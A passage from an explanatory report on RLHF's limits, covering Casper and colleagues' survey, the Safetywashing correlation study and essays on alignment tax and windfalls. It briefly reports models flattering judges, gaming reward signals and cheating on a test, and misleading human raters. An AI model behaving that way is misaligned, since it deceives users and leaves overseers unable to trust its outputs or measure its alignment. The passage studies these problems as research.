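Later in 2023, Casper and colleagues surveyed RLHF's problems and divided them into tractable ones, which improved RLHF methods could reasonably address, and fundamental ones, which would take an approach that is no longer RLHF to overcome. They count 13 tractable and ten fundamental problems, though they describe the boundary as soft. The reward model has the largest share of fundamental problems, at four out of five.

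A fundamental problem is that a comparison records which answer a judge prefers, but not by how much. Suppose a judge always rates answers of type A as 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the judge notices their merit only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise rates them 0. The judge prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, even though B averages 4 on the judge's own ratings. Asking for scores instead would reveal B's higher average, but the judgements would be less consistent.

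Another problem is that people judge difficult work badly even with plenty of time, so more careful labelling would not have been enough. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Some of these problems have moved since 2023, as work described in earlier sections shows:

| Problem | Casper and colleagues' label | Since 2023 |
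|---|---|---|
| Judges' biases, which models learn to flatter | Tractable | GPT-5 scored about two-thirds lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o |
| Unstable reinforcement learning | Tractable | DPO avoids it, and larger batches improved PPO |
| Narrower answers and worse calibration | Tractable | Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses; OpenAI's newest model often does |
| People can't judge difficult tasks | Fundamental | Programs now mark mathematics and code |
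| People can be misled | Fundamental | Wen and colleagues showed it in an experiment, though critics dispute how typical it is |
| Models exploit flaws in the reward | Fundamental | Cheating ranges from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test |
| One reward can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | ChatGPT users can choose a personality |

The biggest advance on a fundamental problem came from replacing the human judge with a program, much as the definition of such a problem implies. This method hasn't reached advice or other work without an answer key, where people or LLM judges still evaluate the responses. Letting users choose an assistant's personality changes its manner but does little for people who disagree about what it should refuse to do.

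Two warnings in the survey by Casper and colleagues came true at OpenAI. They wrote that tight budgets would push companies to use free data from their users, which could be biased, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 used clicks from users as a reward signal. They also expected RLHF to work less well in long conversations, which cost more to judge, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

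Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described similar limits in a 2024 post that Willison quoted. He called a reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters tend to like instead of whether a problem has been solved. He added that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game it, and that nobody had convincingly achieved real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within months, DeepSeek's R1 showed that verifiable rewards could produce large gains in mathematics. An objective reward for summarising an article, Karpathy's example, is still difficult to design, and rubrics only approximate one.

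In 2025, OpenAI, in its account of the GPT-4o update, and Kalai and colleagues, in their paper on guessing, both acknowledged that the signals developers use can reward the wrong thing. Critics outside the companies go further and worry that RLHF hides problems by removing only what looks bad to a judge. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak judges, and study what goes wrong. He also expects that without RLHF, companies would have covered the same faults with cruder fixes.

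### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a measure of alignment improves whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can report progress on alignment without having done any alignment work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often alignment measures rise with capability in this way. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as mathematics problems and medical questions, into a single capability score for each model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests.

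They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and −100 per cent means it is exactly reversed. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40 as low. A second comparison used the computing spent on training. In every row of this table, a higher test score means safer behaviour:

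| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench (LLM judge marks conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors' votes) | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The two built on preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, behaved much like ordinary capability tests, which makes sense because people like answers from more capable models. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

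All 26 models had already had some kind of chat training, so the comparison can't show how much that training added. InstructGPT gives a better idea of its effect, because people preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But once every developer trains its models to chat, the remaining differences in win rate mostly reflect capability. So a rising Arena score in 2024 was weak evidence of better alignment.

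A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety training can rise together without one causing the other. A team could also lower a correlation by choosing models that had received particular safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations describe only the models tested, and said they work best within one family of models.

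The team nevertheless uses them to advise safety researchers to leave whatever improves with scale to the companies and work on what doesn't. By that standard, safety budgets should go to reducing sycophancy rather than raising general win rates. Sycophancy has since fallen in some more capable models, but OpenAI had to train against it.

### Alignment that pays for itself

The drop in InstructGPT's reading and translation scores was an alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines more broadly as the extra cost of making an AI aligned. Christiano distinguishes between persuading developers to accept this tax and reducing it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) proposes a better possibility, that alignment work could make a system more capable, so even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt that work.

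RLHF is the essay's main example. It made GPT-4 both more useful and less toxic than its base version, and every leading laboratory adopted it. The essay also quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but larger ones more capable. Its writers concede that RLHF "probably won't scale" to much more powerful systems, but they hope for stronger techniques with the same commercial appeal. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the company AE Studio, suggested in the comments that building other people's interests into a system's own goals might be one such technique, since many social skills could depend on it.

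Readers made three objections that bear on preference training. One was that RLHF combines several goals, only some of which are commercially worthwhile. A developer that told its judges to reward helpfulness and ignore harm would probably get a more capable product, so training for harmlessness still reduces capability. The reply was that the whole method improves models on balance, which is true but doesn't answer the point about harmlessness.

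Another objection was that even when alignment work improves a model, a laboratory gives up capability if it could have gained more by spending the same money elsewhere. The writers answered that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. OpenAI's finding that RLHF was better value than larger models for its customers' tasks suggests that this was true in 2022.

The most serious objection is that RLHF may improve today's products on average without reducing the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. The writers accepted that these are different effects and said they valued only techniques that would also make safe systems easier to build.

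*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax more narrowly, as an investment in alignment that lowers a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. A windfall is an investment in alignment that raises them. The same method can produce both. Teaching ChatGPT to follow instructions was a windfall, while teaching it not to flatter was closer to a tax, at least in the short run, as the backlash over GPT-4o's removal suggests. Companies have a reason to pursue windfalls without prompting from alignment researchers, but for taxes, someone has to accept the lost profit or find a way to reduce it.
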